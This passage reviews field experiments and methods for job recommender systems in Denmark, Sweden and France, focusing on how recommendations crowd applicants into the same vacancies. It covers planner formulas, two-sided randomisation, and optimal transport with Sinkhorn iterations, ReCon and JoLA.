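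In areas where few people received advice, recommendations raised working hours about four times as much for people whose listed occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for people whose occupations had many. Vacancy information seemed to help more when the listed occupations had many vacancies, but the difference was not significant. People unemployed for more than 109 days tended to benefit more from all three kinds of advice.

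In a 2023 presentation, Altmann and colleagues concluded that a full roll-out could not improve everyone's prospects in this setting, so policymakers have to decide whom to advise. Giving recommendations only to people in crowded occupations would reduce the number of recipients and reach those who gain most. This targeting would work less well if the recipients compete mainly with each other. For example, if all the cooks in a town get the advice and nobody else does, the recipients may be a small share of the town's job seekers but make up all the applicants to its school kitchens.

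### Sweden's three lotteries

The Swedish trial recommended individual vacancies instead of occupations. Platsbanken, the country's largest online job board, belongs to the public employment service and carries almost all Swedish vacancies. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot built a recommender for the board and tested it from April 2021 to March 2022 (*How can AI improve search and matching?*, 2023).

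The recommender used collaborative filtering, which suggests items that people with similar behaviour looked at. Every day, it used the previous 30 days of clicks to select up to ten vacancies for each user who had clicked on at least three. The site showed the first four under the heading "Suggestions for you" at the bottom of the page.

Because this method can send many people to the same popular jobs, Le Barbanchon and colleagues removed vacancies with more than 200 clicks in the past 30 days, about 15 per cent of the total. The remaining recommendations still overlapped. A vacancy with 60 clicks had a 50 per cent chance of appearing on at least one person's list, and if it did, it appeared on about 100 lists on average.

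The researchers randomized at three levels. About 1.9 million users had an even chance of seeing recommendations. Each of the 605,000 vacancies had an even chance of being eligible for recommendation, and the site never recommended ineligible ones, even when the algorithm picked them. From November 2021, the researchers also split each commuting zone into high-skilled and low-skilled job markets, paired similar markets, and made every vacancy ineligible in one randomly chosen market of each pair. They left Stockholm out of this third randomization because no other zone resembled it.

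Two-sided randomisation, which randomises vacancies as well as people, lets researchers measure crowding at the recommended jobs. If only people were randomised, researchers would have to compare recommended vacancies with others that differ anyway, because the algorithm picks jobs that people like. Randomising vacancies too lets them compare recommended vacancies with ones that the algorithm also picked but the site held back. Users without recommendations have no reason to treat these two groups of vacancies differently, so if they get fewer jobs at the vacancies recommended to others, the cause is added competition. The French email experiment also randomised both job seekers and firms.

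### What the Swedish recommendations did

Users with recommendations clicked on the recommended vacancies 44 per cent more often than the control group did, and applied for them 31 per cent more often. They clicked on and applied for other vacancies slightly less often. Their total clicks rose by 0.4 per cent, and their total applications did not change significantly.

Recommendations raised employment slightly. In the 2023 version, about 60.6 per cent of the control group had earnings at some point after the trial began, and recommendations raised this share by 0.4 percentage points, or 0.7 per cent. An undated abstract by Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, appears to be newer and puts the gain at 0.6 per cent within six months. It also lowers the estimated effect of a recommendation on the chance of working for the recommended employer,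 from a 10 per cent increase to 5 per cent. The more detailed figures below come from the 2023 version and may have changed as well.

To see where the hires came from, Le Barbanchon and colleagues listed 59 million pairs, each made up of a registered user and a vacancy the algorithm had picked for them, whether or not the site showed it to them. The table gives applications per 1,000 pairs and hires per 100,000 pairs.

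| | Vacancy open to recommendation | Vacancy held back |
|---|---|---|
| User with recommendations | 12.3 applications, 49.0 hires | 9.9 applications, 45.0 hires |
| User without recommendations | 10.2 applications, 45.7 hires | 10.2 applications, 46.4 hires |

Users without recommendations applied equally often to vacancies that could be recommended and those that could not, as expected, but got 1.5 per cent fewer jobs at the ones that could. This difference is the trial's measure of congestion. Its standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so the true loss could be zero or close to 5 per cent.

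Users with recommendations got 3.3 more jobs per 100,000 pairs than other users at the vacancies the site showed them, and 1.4 fewer at the vacancies it held back. The net gain is about 2 per cent, though the range of uncertainty just includes zero. The 10 per cent figure is larger because it counts a move from a held-back vacancy to a recommended one twice, adding the job lost at the first to the job gained at the second.

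Le Barbanchon and colleagues attribute only 0.05 percentage points of lost employment to congestion. This counts only the losses on jobs that people got because of the recommendations, but the same 1.5 per cent reduction also affects everyone else who applied for those vacancies. Comparing users with and without recommendations misses that effect because it is the same for both groups.

Congestion can be small for each person even if every extra hire displaces somebody. Vacancies open to recommendation received 1.9 per cent more applications than those held back. If employers hired the same number of people, each application's chance of success would fall by about 1.9 per cent, close to the measured fall of 1.5 per cent. Le Barbanchon and colleagues also found no significant increase in hiring at firms with more vacancies open to recommendation, although they note that the test may have been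 too weak to detect one. The results are therefore compatible with either full displacement spread over many applicants or very little displacement.

The lottery among markets doesn't settle the question either. Held-back vacancies received 4.4 per cent fewer applications in markets with recommendations than in markets without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but a fall of about 12 per cent can't be ruled out. Employment at the firms posting these vacancies was about 3.6 per cent higher in markets with recommendations, with a standard error of 2.3 points. If the 0.7 per cent gain had come entirely at the expense of an equally large control group, that group's employment would have fallen by about 0.35 per cent, which is too small a loss for this test to detect.

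There is some evidence that the recommendations filled jobs that would otherwise have attracted few applicants. Recommended vacancies were less popular than those people found themselves, receiving 10.0 clicks from control users in their first month compared with 12.4. The employment gains were concentrated among the least popular vacancies. In the newer abstract, Le Barbanchon and colleagues report larger effects for advertisements with several openings, where an extra applicant reduces the others' chances by less. They found no such difference in the 2023 version.

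### Why the two countries may have had different results

Le Barbanchon and colleagues think personalisation explains why they found less congestion than the Danish trial. Platsbanken gave each user a separate list of vacancies drawn from the whole country, while the Danish dashboard chose from five destinations per occupation. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because neither trial compared personalised recommendations with coarser ones. The filter on popular vacancies may also have reduced congestion, but the Swedish researchers did not test the recommender without it.

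The trials also differed in the share of people who received advice. About half of the users in the Swedish trial received recommendations, and the trial compared markets at that level only with markets that had none. In Denmark, people with advice still gained when half of job seekers had it, but the gains disappeared above 75 per cent. A Danish trial limited to 50 per cent would also have found gains for people with advice and no harm to the control group. The Swedish results therefore don't show that recommendations for individual vacancies would still help if everyone received them.

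A second Danish trial could show whether the effect of scale repeats. *The more, the better?* (Mahlstedt, Sebald and Simon, 2024) is the registration for a year-long experiment, starting in June 2024, with new kinds of advice on the same dashboard. The researchers planned to include about 80,000 job seekers, plus people who became unemployed over the following six months. They would give advice to 30 per cent of job seekers in some municipalities and 75 per cent in the others. The registration gives no results.

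People also responded much less in Sweden. Danish benefit recipients, all of them unemployed, saw the advice at the top of a page they had to visit every week. The Swedish suggestions appeared at the bottom of the page, and many users already had jobs. Total applications in Sweden barely changed, and the estimated effect on employment was less than a tenth of the earnings gain in the parts of Denmark where few people received advice. A more prominent or persuasive version of the Swedish recommender could therefore bring larger gains and more congestion.

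## France's La Bonne Boîte: recommending firms to maximise total hires

The Swedish researchers limited crowding with a simple filter that removed the most popular vacancies. In France, Behaghel and colleagues wrote a formula for total hires that accounted for crowding, and chose the recommendations that maximised this total.

The researchers worked with La Bonne Boîte ("the right firm"), a website that the French public employment service has run since 2015. Users enter an occupation and an area, and the site lists local firms that are likely to hire, whether or not they have advertised a vacancy. It includes contact details so that users can approach the firms directly.

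Software uses records of past hiring to predict how many people each establishment will hire in each occupation, and the site lists the establishments whose predicted hires pass a threshold for that occupation. Establishments with 10 per cent more predicted hires later hired about 9 per cent more unemployed people, though the predictions explained only 37 per cent of the variation between establishments. In normal use, the site shows only firms that hire in the occupation a user enters, so it can't help a cook in a town with too many cooks find a different kind of work.

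Behaghel and colleagues randomly chose 94 of France's 404 commuting zones, then emailed a random two thirds of the registered job seekers there between 19 November and 4 December 2019. After excluding people who had already found work or left the register, they compared 533,557 people in the email group with 266,740 in the control group. They recommended 38,810 establishments, picked at random from the 98,366 on the site in those zones. Each person got two or four emails, each linking to at most two firms, so nobody received more than eight recommendations.

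### The formula for total hires

The model imagines a planner who sets the chance of recommending each firm to each job seeker. The planner maximises this sum over all pairs of a person *i* and a firm *j*:

expected hires = sum of r(i, j) × a(i)^d(i, j) × s(j) × b(j)^d(i, j)

- r(i, j) is the chance that the planner recommends the firm to the person;
- a(i)^d(i, j) is the chance that the person then applies;
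- s(j) is the share of its applications that the firm considers;
- b(j)^d(i, j) is the chance that the firm hires an applicant it has considered.

The exponent d(i, j) is the distance, in steps, between the person's occupation and the one the firm hires in, on a network that links occupations people can move between without retraining. If the two occupations are the same, the distance is zero, and the chances of applying and of being hired after consideration both equal 1. The numbers a and b are each either 0.82 or 0.94, so at a distance of two steps each chance is either 0.67 or 0.88.

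Only s(j) depends on what other people do. In the version that Behaghel and colleagues used, it is

s(j) = 1 / [1 + (A(j) / C(j))³]^(1/3)

where A(j) is the number of applications the firm receives and C(j) acts as a soft limit. (The general formula has an adjustable exponent γ and a constant Γ, which equals 1 when γ is 3.) A firm with far fewer applications than C considers nearly all of them. It considers 79 per cent when A equals C, and 48 per cent when A is twice C. The number it considers keeps rising as more people apply, but never reaches C.

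On this curve, each applicant has a chance s of being considered, but one more application raises the number considered by only about s⁴. When A equals C, the chance is 0.79 and the increase is 0.40.

The soft limit is the product of three numbers:

C(j) = m(j) × V(j) × t(j)

V(j) is the firm's predicted hires, and t(j) is the number of recommendations available per predicted hire in the firm's part of the local labour market. m(j) represents the firm's efficiency at screening applications and is either 0.5 or 1.5. Behaghel and colleagues chose plausible values for a, b and m rather than estimating them, and gave each person and firm one of the two values at random.

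### Two firms and a group of cooks

Suppose the planner can send each cook in a town either to a restaurant chain that hires cooks or to a school caterer that hires catering assistants, an occupation one step away. Both firms have a soft limit of 10, and a and b are 0.94 throughout. In this model, a cook who is the only applicant is almost certain to be hired if sent to the chain and has a 0.88 chance if sent to the caterer. A single-user rule therefore sends every cook to the chain.

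| Number of cooks | Best division (chain / caterer) | Expected hires | Expected hires if all go to the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 / 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 6 / 4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 10 / 10 | 15.2 | 9.6 |
| 40 | 20 / 20 | 18.6 | 9.9 |

The planner sends the first five cooks to the chain. A sixth would add 0.81 hires there but 0.88 at the caterer, so that cook goes to the caterer.

A hard cap of ten recommendations per firm, added to the single-user rule, would do worse with both small and large groups. With ten cooks, it would still send everyone to the chain, for 7.9 hires instead of 9.1. With 40 cooks, it would leave 20 without a recommendation, although their applications would have added 3.4 hires.

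In this example the soft limit stays at 10 however many cooks there are, but in the experiment it rose in proportion to the number of recommendations available locally. Sending twice as many emails would roughly double both A and C and leave s unchanged. The employment service can therefore use the formula to divide a given number of recommendations among firms, but not to decide how many to send.

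### Finding the best recommendations

Each commuting zone has about two million probabilities to choose, too many to set one by one. Behaghel and colleagues instead gave every pair a score, a weighted sum of the firm's predicted hires, the occupational distance and the values of a, b and m. They turned the scores into probabilities:

p(i, j) = exp(score of i and j) / sum of exp(score of i and k) over all firms k

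A computer then only had to find, for each of the 94 zones, the few weights that gave the most expected hires. The best weights penalise distance lightly where job seekers and predicted hires are in different occupations, and heavily where the two are well matched. The result is the best plan that a score of this kind can produce, but a more flexible plan might do better. Optimal transport is another way to handle so many choices, by assigning whole groups of people and jobs at once.

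For each person, the software drew firms at random using these probabilities. With N draws, the chance of recommending a firm at least once is

r(i, j) = 1 − (1 − p(i, j))^N

so a firm with p = 0.1 has a 57 per cent chance of reaching someone who gets eight draws. About 62 per cent of the recommendations were for firms that hire in the person's own occupation.

Drawing at random also spreads people out, because two cooks with identical profiles usually get different lists.

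### Why random draws make the effect measurable

The planner is more likely to recommend pairs that would probably lead to a hire anyway, so simply comparing recommended pairs with other pairs would be misleading. Suppose the planner recommends each of 10,000 strong pairs with probability 0.5 and each of 10,000 weak pairs with probability 0.1. Four per cent of strong pairs and 1 per cent of weak pairs end in a hire, whether or not they are recommended.

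| | Strong pairs | Weak pairs | Hires | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 5,000 | 1,000 | 210 | 3.5% |
| Not recommended | 5,000 | 9,000 | 290 | 2.1% |
| Not recommended, reweighted | 5,000 | 1,000 | 210 | 3.5% |

The recommended pairs seem to do much better only because a larger share of them are strong. The last row corrects for this by giving each pair that wasn't recommended a weight of r / (1 − r), which is 1 for strong pairs and 1/9 for weak ones. Both groups then have the same mix of strong and weak pairs, and the difference disappears, as it should.

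Behaghel and colleagues knew these probabilities exactly because they had computed them. Researchers who study other people's decisions have to estimate such probabilities and may get them wrong. The method works only if every probability is above 0 and below 1. If a system always recommended a firm to everyone of a certain kind, there would be no similar people without the recommendation to compare them with.

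### Small effects on employment

Behaghel and colleagues followed both groups for about four months, until the Covid-19 lockdown of March 2020. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the emails had no effect.

| Found a job | Control group | Effect of the emails, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contract | 19% | +0.08 | 0.42 |
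| Long-term contract | 4% | −0.07 | 0.16 |
| Short-term contract | 15.4% | +0.14 | 0.09 |
| Short-term contract at a firm on the site | 5.7% | +0.11 | 0.04 |
| Short-term contract at another firm | 9.7% | +0.03 | 0.67 |

The 0.14-point rise on short-term contracts is an increase of about 1 per cent, or some 760 people. It is the main result in the paper's abstract, but the evidence for it is weak, and the effect on finding any job could easily be zero.

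The comparison of pairs gives a clearer result. A recommendation raised the chance that a particular person would be hired by a particular firm from 0.042 to 0.049 per cent, an increase of 18 per cent with a p-value of 0.03. Conference slides by Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, *The Potential of Recommender Systems on the Labor Market* (2024), also give a lower estimate of 15 per cent, with a p-value of 0.06.

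Behaghel and colleagues think more people found jobs mainly because of the recommendations to particular firms. The estimates only partly support this. Even eight recommendations, at 0.0073 percentage points each, would raise someone's chance of finding a job by about 0.06 points, roughly half the 0.11-point rise at firms on the site. The rest may be due to chance or to people using the site more. The emails raised the share of people using it by about 3 points, from about 20 per cent in the control group.

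In an earlier version, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues emphasised a 2 per cent rise in job finding among women. The 2024 paper still shows an effect of that size for women on short-term contracts and none for men, but two machine-learning tests found no significant differences between groups. Hazard, one of the five economists, lists the paper as conditionally accepted by *Econometrica*, with the same main figures in the abstract. It is not in any of the journal's issues up to September 2026 listed by the economics index RePEc.

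### Which applications succeed

French employers have to report every hire, so Behaghel and colleagues could see who got a job at which firm. They had no records of applications, so they asked a sample of job seekers which of the recommended firms they had contacted, and only 26 per cent replied. Dividing the share of pairs of job seeker and recommended firm that ended in a hire by the share that led to an application gives a success rate of about 0.7 per cent, or one hire per 143 applications.

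Applications to firms on the site in general succeeded far less often, about once in 386, when weighted to represent all pairs in the same zone with an occupational distance below four. The pairs that the planner favoured were therefore 2.7 times as productive. The success rates of applications to recommended firms show where the advantage came from:

| Recommended firm | Hires per 1,000 applications | p-value of the difference |
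|---|---|---|
| Predicted hiring above the median | 9.5 | below 0.01 |
| Predicted hiring below the median | 2.8 | |
| In the person's own occupation | 7.5 | 0.12 |
| In another occupation | 5.0 | |
| In a tighter local market | 8.9 | 0.12 |
| In a less tight local market | 6.0 | |

The hiring forecast matters most, and job seekers don't seem to know much about it. Applications to firms with high forecasts were more than three times as likely to succeed as applications to firms with low forecasts. Yet without a recommendation, people would have applied to about 6.7 per cent of the high-forecast firms and 5.3 per cent of the low-forecast ones. The employment service therefore has information that could help people choose where to apply.

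Recommending firms in other occupations was less effective. Firms hired applicants from neighbouring occupations about a third less often, and the better prospects there did not fully offset this. The two groups are not directly comparable, though, because the planner mostly sent people to other occupations when their own already had poor prospects.

The figure of 2.7 compares the planner's choices with the average firm on the site. No group in the trial received recommendations from a single-user rule, which would simply pick the firm most likely to hire each person. Such a rule might have achieved an even higher success rate as long as few people followed its advice. The trial therefore shows that hiring forecasts are useful, but not how much the planner gained by taking crowding into account.

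One hire per 143 applications is also an average, and an extra application may add less than that to total hires, because a successful applicant may have displaced someone else. The applicant may also have sent it in place of another application. According to the slides, job seekers sent about 40 applications each over the four months, and the emails did not significantly raise that number. Since 19 per cent found work, about one application in 210 succeeded. If each extra application to a recommended firm replaced an ordinary one, it would take about 500 such switches to produce one more hire among the people who got the emails.

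### Too few extra applications to measure crowding

The survey did not ask about firms that people had not been recommended, so Behaghel and colleagues had to infer that the emails raised the application rate by one percentage point. They divided the rise in hires per pair by the success rate of an application (0.0073 / 0.7 ≈ 0.01). This assumes that a recommendation doesn't change an applicant's chance of being hired, and that people who applied because of the emails were as suitable as those who would have applied anyway.

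Such a small response made crowding hard to measure, even though the trial varied how often firms were recommended. Behaghel and colleagues assigned each firm a low or high value of screening efficiency, m, at random. The planner recommended firms with the low value to 41 people on average, and firms with the high value to 85. But if only one recommendation in a hundred leads to an extra application, firms with the low value received about 0.4 extra applications each, and firms with the high value 0.85. A typical firm already received about ten applications from job seekers in the same or neighbouring occupations, so total applications differed by only about 4 per cent between the two groups.

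Applications led to 7.7 hires per 1,000 at firms with few recommendations and 6.6 at firms with many (p = 0.09). Behaghel and colleagues take this as a sign of crowding, but the measured fall is 13 per cent, and even complete displacement would have lowered the hiring rate by only about 4 per cent. Chance probably accounts for much of the difference, and the data are too imprecise to show whether there was a small fall or none.

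Behaghel and colleagues also looked for displacement across whole labour markets. They compared the 94 zones in the trial with the zones left out of it, and compared control job seekers who were more exposed to other people's recommendations with those who were less exposed. Both estimates were too imprecise to show whether displacement occurred, so some or all of the roughly 760 additional hires may have been for jobs that other job seekers would otherwise have got.

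The planner's formula also wrongly assumes that everyone applies when recommended a firm in their own occupation, and that nobody applies without a recommendation. People ignored most of the recommendations, and would have sent most of their applications to these firms even without the emails. Most of the competition at each firm therefore came from applicants the formula left out. A better formula would start from the applications each firm already receives and add those the emails would prompt.

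Behaghel and colleagues suggest that repeated emails or advice from caseworkers could persuade more people to apply. If more people do apply, there is reason to measure crowding again, because in Denmark the gains vanished once most local job seekers had advice. La Bonne Boîte lists only about ten firms per occupation in an average French commuting zone, with another hundred in neighbouring occupations.

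## Assigning job advertisements collectively: optimal transport

The planner behind the French emails chose among firms that might each hire several people. An advertised vacancy usually goes to one person, so a service that recommends advertisements has to be more careful about who sees which one. Another team of researchers worked with the same employment service on how to rank vacancies well for each person and how to keep those rankings from sending everyone to the same few jobs.

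### The best ranking for one job seeker

In the model by Bied and colleagues, the best ranking for a job seeker depends partly on how much the person would gain from each job. An employment service can observe applications and hires, but not gains. The model infers the gain from the application rate, because people are more likely to apply when a job would benefit them more. If personal tastes follow a logistic distribution, a common bell-shaped curve, the value of showing someone a vacancy is proportional to

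p(i, j) × [−ln(1 − a(i, j))]

where a(i, j) is the chance that person *i* applies for vacancy *j*, and p(i, j) is the chance that the application leads to a hire. Two invented vacancies show how this differs from simpler rankings:

| | Chance of applying | Chance of a hire after applying | Hires per 1,000 people shown | Value × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancy A | 50% | 2% | 10 | 13.9 |
| Vacancy B | 20% | 6% | 12 | 13.4 |

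Vacancy B leads to more hires, but A is worth slightly more because the people who get it want it more. However, people apply for fewer than one in a hundred recommended vacancies, and at such low rates −ln(1 − a) is almost equal to a, so ranking by expected hires is nearly as good.

Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues (2021), in *Designing labor market recommender systems*, used past records to measure the drawback of ranking vacancies only by a job seeker's chance of being hired. The median job seeker would need 12 applications to vacancies chosen this way for an even chance of a job, compared with 54 to vacancies chosen by a score for stated preferences. But the jobs chosen by hiring chance often paid less than people had asked for, offered shorter contracts or didn't use their skills. Multiplying the chance of being hired by the preference score kept most of the reduction in applications.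 It also reduced the loss on the preference score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.67 to 0.20 for the fifth of job seekers who had lost the most.

### Two field experiments

Bied and colleagues then tested rankings on job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. In March 2022 they emailed 102,314 people a link to personal recommendations, and 18,947 opened the list. In June 2023 they emailed 150,000, and 30,973 opened it. Each person saw ten vacancies from one randomly chosen algorithm. Nobody went without recommendations, so the experiments can compare algorithms but can't show whether recommendations help people find work.

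They began with two algorithms that ranked vacancies very differently. One used a neural network trained on past hires to predict new ones. The other gave each vacancy a preference score, based on how well it fitted the occupation, skills, pay and other criteria in a person's file. On average, the vacancy ranked first for hiring came 2,027th for preference, and the one ranked first for preference came 4,403rd for hiring.

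In 2022, people gave the highest ratings to a method that combined hiring predictions with stated preferences. It kept the half of the candidate vacancies with the best hiring predictions and sorted them by preference. People clicked on about 4.8 per cent of these vacancies, compared with 4.2 per cent of those chosen by preference alone. Hiring predictions alone did almost as well as the combination, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on stated preferences than for combining the two.

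For 2023, the researchers added an algorithm that predicted applications, and another that combined preferences with predicted applications to improve the hiring forecast. People applied about twice as often for vacancies from these two as for those from the preference ranking. There were too few hires to compare the algorithms reliably. The researchers estimated with their model that an application for a vacancy from the combined algorithm was 3.2 times as likely to succeed as one from the preference ranking, though the chance was still below 1.5 per cent. They also estimated that the combined algorithm came close to the best possible ranking. That comparison probably favours the algorithm, because they estimated the best ranking using the algorithm's own score, which was the only statistically significant one of the five scores in their hiring estimate.

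All these lists came from separate rankings. Bied and colleagues note that accounting for competition would mean solving a single assignment problem for everybody, with a limit on how often each vacancy can be recommended. They suggest optimal transport for this.

### Filling in the whole table at once

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving things from where they are to where people need them at the lowest total cost. In job recommendation, it moves job seekers' attention to vacancies, and a better match has a lower cost.

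The starting point is a table of scores with a row for each job seeker and a column for each job. Suppose each score is the chance that the employer would hire the person if nobody else applied, and each job has one place:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hugo | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Iris | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Separate rankings send all three people to job 1. Their scores there add up to 2.4, but the expected number of hires is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.994. The six ways to send one person to each job have totals between 1.1 and 2.0. The best sends Gita to job 2, Hugo to job 1 and Iris to job 3, for 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.0 expected hires.

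An exposure cap, which limits how many people see each job, wouldn't necessarily produce this assignment. If the software recommends each job only once and serves people in the order of the table, Gita gets job 1, Hugo job 2 and Iris job 3, for a total of 1.6. Hugo needs job 1 more than Gita does, because his next best chance is 0.3 and hers is 0.8, but the software has to compare the rows to find this out.

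With thousands of people, a computer can't try every assignment. Instead it fills in a second table, where x(i, j) is the amount of person *i*'s attention that goes to job *j*. It chooses the entries that maximise

sum of x(i, j) × s(i, j) − ε × sum of x(i, j) × ln x(i, j)

where s(i, j) is the score. No entry can be negative, each row has to add up to a fixed total r(i), and each column has to add up to a fixed total c(j). The row totals say how much attention each person has to give, and the column totals say how much each job may receive. In the example, all six totals are 1.

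The first sum is the total score. The second, together with its minus sign, is the entropy of the table, which is larger when the entries are more even. The weight ε sets how much evenness counts. When ε is close to zero, the result is the best assignment, and when ε is very large, every cell in the example approaches one third.

### Sinkhorn's iterations

The entropy term also makes the problem much quicker to solve, as the mathematician Marco Cuturi pointed out in 2013. With it, the solution always has the form

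x(i, j) = u(i) × exp(s(i, j) / ε) × v(j)

so the computer needs only one multiplier for each row and one for each column. For 60,299 job seekers and 18,873 vacancies, that is about 79,000 numbers instead of more than a billion.

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the multipliers by correcting the rows and columns in turn. It starts with every v(j) equal to 1 and repeats two steps:

1. u(i) = r(i) / sum over *j* of exp(s(i, j) / ε) × v(j), which makes every row add up correctly;
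2. v(j) = c(j) / sum over *i* of exp(s(i, j) / ε) × u(i), which makes every column add up correctly.

Correcting the columns upsets the rows slightly, but the errors shrink each time. With ε = 0.2 in the example, the first correction of the rows leaves column totals of 2.27, 0.51 and 0.23, so job 1 has more than twice the attention it may receive. After ten steps, every row and column total is within 0.1 per cent of 1, and the shares, rounded to whole percentages, are:

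| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 24% | 70% | 5% |
| Hugo | 51% | 20% | 30% |
| Iris | 25% | 10% | 65% |

The largest share in each row gives the best assignment. A service could also use the shares as probabilities and draw each person's job at random.

Within a row, sorting by x(i, j) gives the same order as sorting by s(i, j) + ε × ln v(j), so the column multiplier v(j) acts as a penalty on the score that depends only on the job. In the example, the penalties relative to job 3 are 0.49 for job 1 and 0.18 for job 2. Gita's adjusted scores for jobs 1, 2 and 3 are then 0.41, 0.62 and 0.10, so she sees job 2. Hugo's are 0.31, 0.12 and 0.20, so he sees job 1. The penalties work much like prices, which can also balance demand across jobs.

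### Crowding in the French data

Alfonso Naya and colleagues applied this method to the French employment service's records for 2019. Their hiring prediction placed the job a person later got among its top 100 recommendations in 57 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent for the preference score.

It also concentrated people on fewer jobs. In transport and logistics, fewer than one vacancy in ten was any job seeker's top recommendation. In a smaller sample of vacancies with recorded interviews, 5 per cent received 60 per cent of the recommendations, which were more concentrated than the interviews had been.

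To estimate the damage, the researchers assumed that everyone applies for their top recommendation and that employers consider applicants in order of their predicted chance. A person's chance after competition is then

p(i, j) × product of (1 − p(k, j)) over all better-placed rivals *k*

Someone with a 5.6 per cent chance and 90 better-placed rivals who have the same chance would be hired with probability 0.056 × 0.944⁹⁰, or about 0.0003. The table gives medians for all 60,299 job seekers in the sector:

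| | Separate rankings | Transport, largest share | Transport, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals for the recommended job | 229 | 29 | 3 |
| Place in the queue | 90 | 13 | 2 |
| Chance before competition | 5.6% | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| Chance after competition | below 0.1% | 2.4% | 1.1% |

Choosing the largest share recovers a little under half of the chance the algorithm originally predicted. Drawing at random reduces crowding much further, but people's chances are lower because it sends so many of them to unsuitable jobs.

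The near-total collapse under separate rankings is a worst case, because few people follow recommendations in practice. If one in a hundred followed them, the median person would have about two rivals sent by the recommender instead of 229. Low adoption would also reduce the benefit of optimal transport.

### Measuring the spread and its cost

Later studies compare methods by how evenly they spread recommendations. They start from each job's market share, m(j), the fraction of all recommendations that go to it. The congestion measure is

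sum of m(j) × ln m(j), divided by ln M

where M is the number of jobs. It runs from 0, when every recommendation is for the same job, to −1, when all jobs get equal shares. Coverage is the fraction of jobs that at least one person sees. The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 when the shares are equal and approaches 1 as they concentrate on one job. With four jobs, the measures behave like this:

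| Shares of the recommendations | Congestion | Coverage | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 50%, 50%, 0, 0 | −0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | −0.92 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 25% each | −1 | 100% | 0 |

One job gets four times as many recommendations as another even though the congestion score, −0.92, looks close to perfect. None of the measures accounts for whether people suit the jobs, so researchers also report an accuracy measure such as recall, the proportion of people's actual jobs that appear in their top 10 or top 100 recommendations.

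Bied, Perennes and colleagues (2021), in *Congestion-Avoiding Job Recommendation with Optimal Transport*, used these measures on employment service data from the Paris region. They trained two algorithms on about 43,000 hires, then tested them on 110,000 job seekers, 14,200 vacancies and 450 later hires in logistics. These are the results for the better algorithm when the cost in the transport problem is proportional to its score:

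| | Recall, top 10 | Recall, top 100 | Coverage, top 10 | Congestion, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | 0.2% | 0.7% | 100% | −0.99 |
| Separate rankings | 31.4% | 61.6% | 25.2% | −0.64 |
| Transport, ε = 1 | 22.0% | 57.9% | 31.8% | −0.75 |
| Transport, ε = 0.1 | 15.3% | 56.0% | 41.2% | −0.81 |
| Transport, ε = 0.01 | 20.5% | 43.2% | 57.6% | −0.79 |

The researchers call the loss of accuracy at ε = 0.1 moderate, which is true for lists of 100 vacancies, but recall in the top 10 falls by half, and people are more likely to look at 10 vacancies than at 100. More accurate algorithms don't always cause more crowding. The weaker algorithm, a neural network, found fewer of the actual jobs and covered fewer vacancies.

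A smaller ε generally reduced crowding, even though the entropy term favours evenness. This is because the software sorts each row and shows people only the largest entries. When ε is large, many small entries make up each column's total, and the few that reach the top of people's lists can still be for the same jobs. In simulations with 30 people and 10 jobs, average congestion was −0.94 with ε = 100 and −0.996 with ε = 0.01.

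### Adding transport to the training

In these studies, transport rearranges the scores of a finished algorithm. ReCon, the method by Mashayekhi and Lijffijt, makes it part of the training. The algorithm learns by minimising

its usual prediction error + λ × cost of the transport plan

where λ sets the weight of the second term. If the algorithm gives a pair the matching probability p, the transport cost charges −ln p for pairs in the plan and −ln(1 − p) for pairs outside it, in proportion to their shares. Training therefore raises the scores of pairs that belong to a well-spread plan and lowers the rest. The Sinkhorn algorithm is suitable for this because its result changes smoothly with the scores. The developers can also update the trained model as new applications arrive.

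Mashayekhi and Lijffijt tested ReCon on ten days of applications from VDAB, the Flemish employment service, and from CareerBuilder, an American job board. With some settings of λ, it spread recommendations more evenly with almost the same accuracy, and sometimes with better accuracy. In an extended version of the study, they found a similar pattern with an algorithm that uses the content of advertisements and job seekers' profiles instead of only past applications. Training with ReCon took longer than applying transport afterwards. The samples were small, with 1,693 job seekers in Flanders and 3,876 on CareerBuilder.

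In a 2025 *JoLA* paper, Nathan, Bied and colleagues ran ReCon on the same CareerBuilder sample and on a larger one with 42,346 job seekers and 40,542 vacancies. Recall in the top 10 fell from 0.32 to 0.31 in the small sample and from 0.41 to 0.40 in the large one. Congestion improved from −0.92 to −0.94 in the small sample and from −0.90 to −0.97 in the large one. ReCon therefore reduced accuracy very little, but it also did little to relieve congestion in the small sample.

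### Vacancies that hardly anyone applies for

Nathan and colleagues were more concerned with "orphan" jobs, which receive few or no applications. They argue that employers with orphan jobs stop advertising, which leaves fewer vacancies and increases competition for the rest. The argument is plausible, but they don't test it in their experiments.

They define an orphan as a vacancy that appears on fewer than a chosen number of lists. In the tests, each person got ten recommendations and the threshold was eight, the highest whole number of lists that every vacancy in the small sample could appear on. Many of the orphans in these figures were therefore recommended to some people, but to fewer than an equal share.

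One version of their method, JoLA, adds a penalty to the training for each orphan, equal to the square of its shortfall below eight. This gives no help to vacancies that are on nobody's list, because a small change in their scores still leaves them off every list and the algorithm gets no signal to improve. A second version therefore also penalises vacancies with more than eight recommendations, to make room for the others. A third targets the congestion measure directly. The table gives results for the larger sample, with congestion on the same scale as before:

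| | Recall, top 10 | Vacancies with at least eight recommendations | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.41 | 31% | −0.90 |
| ReCon | 0.40 | 49% | −0.97 |
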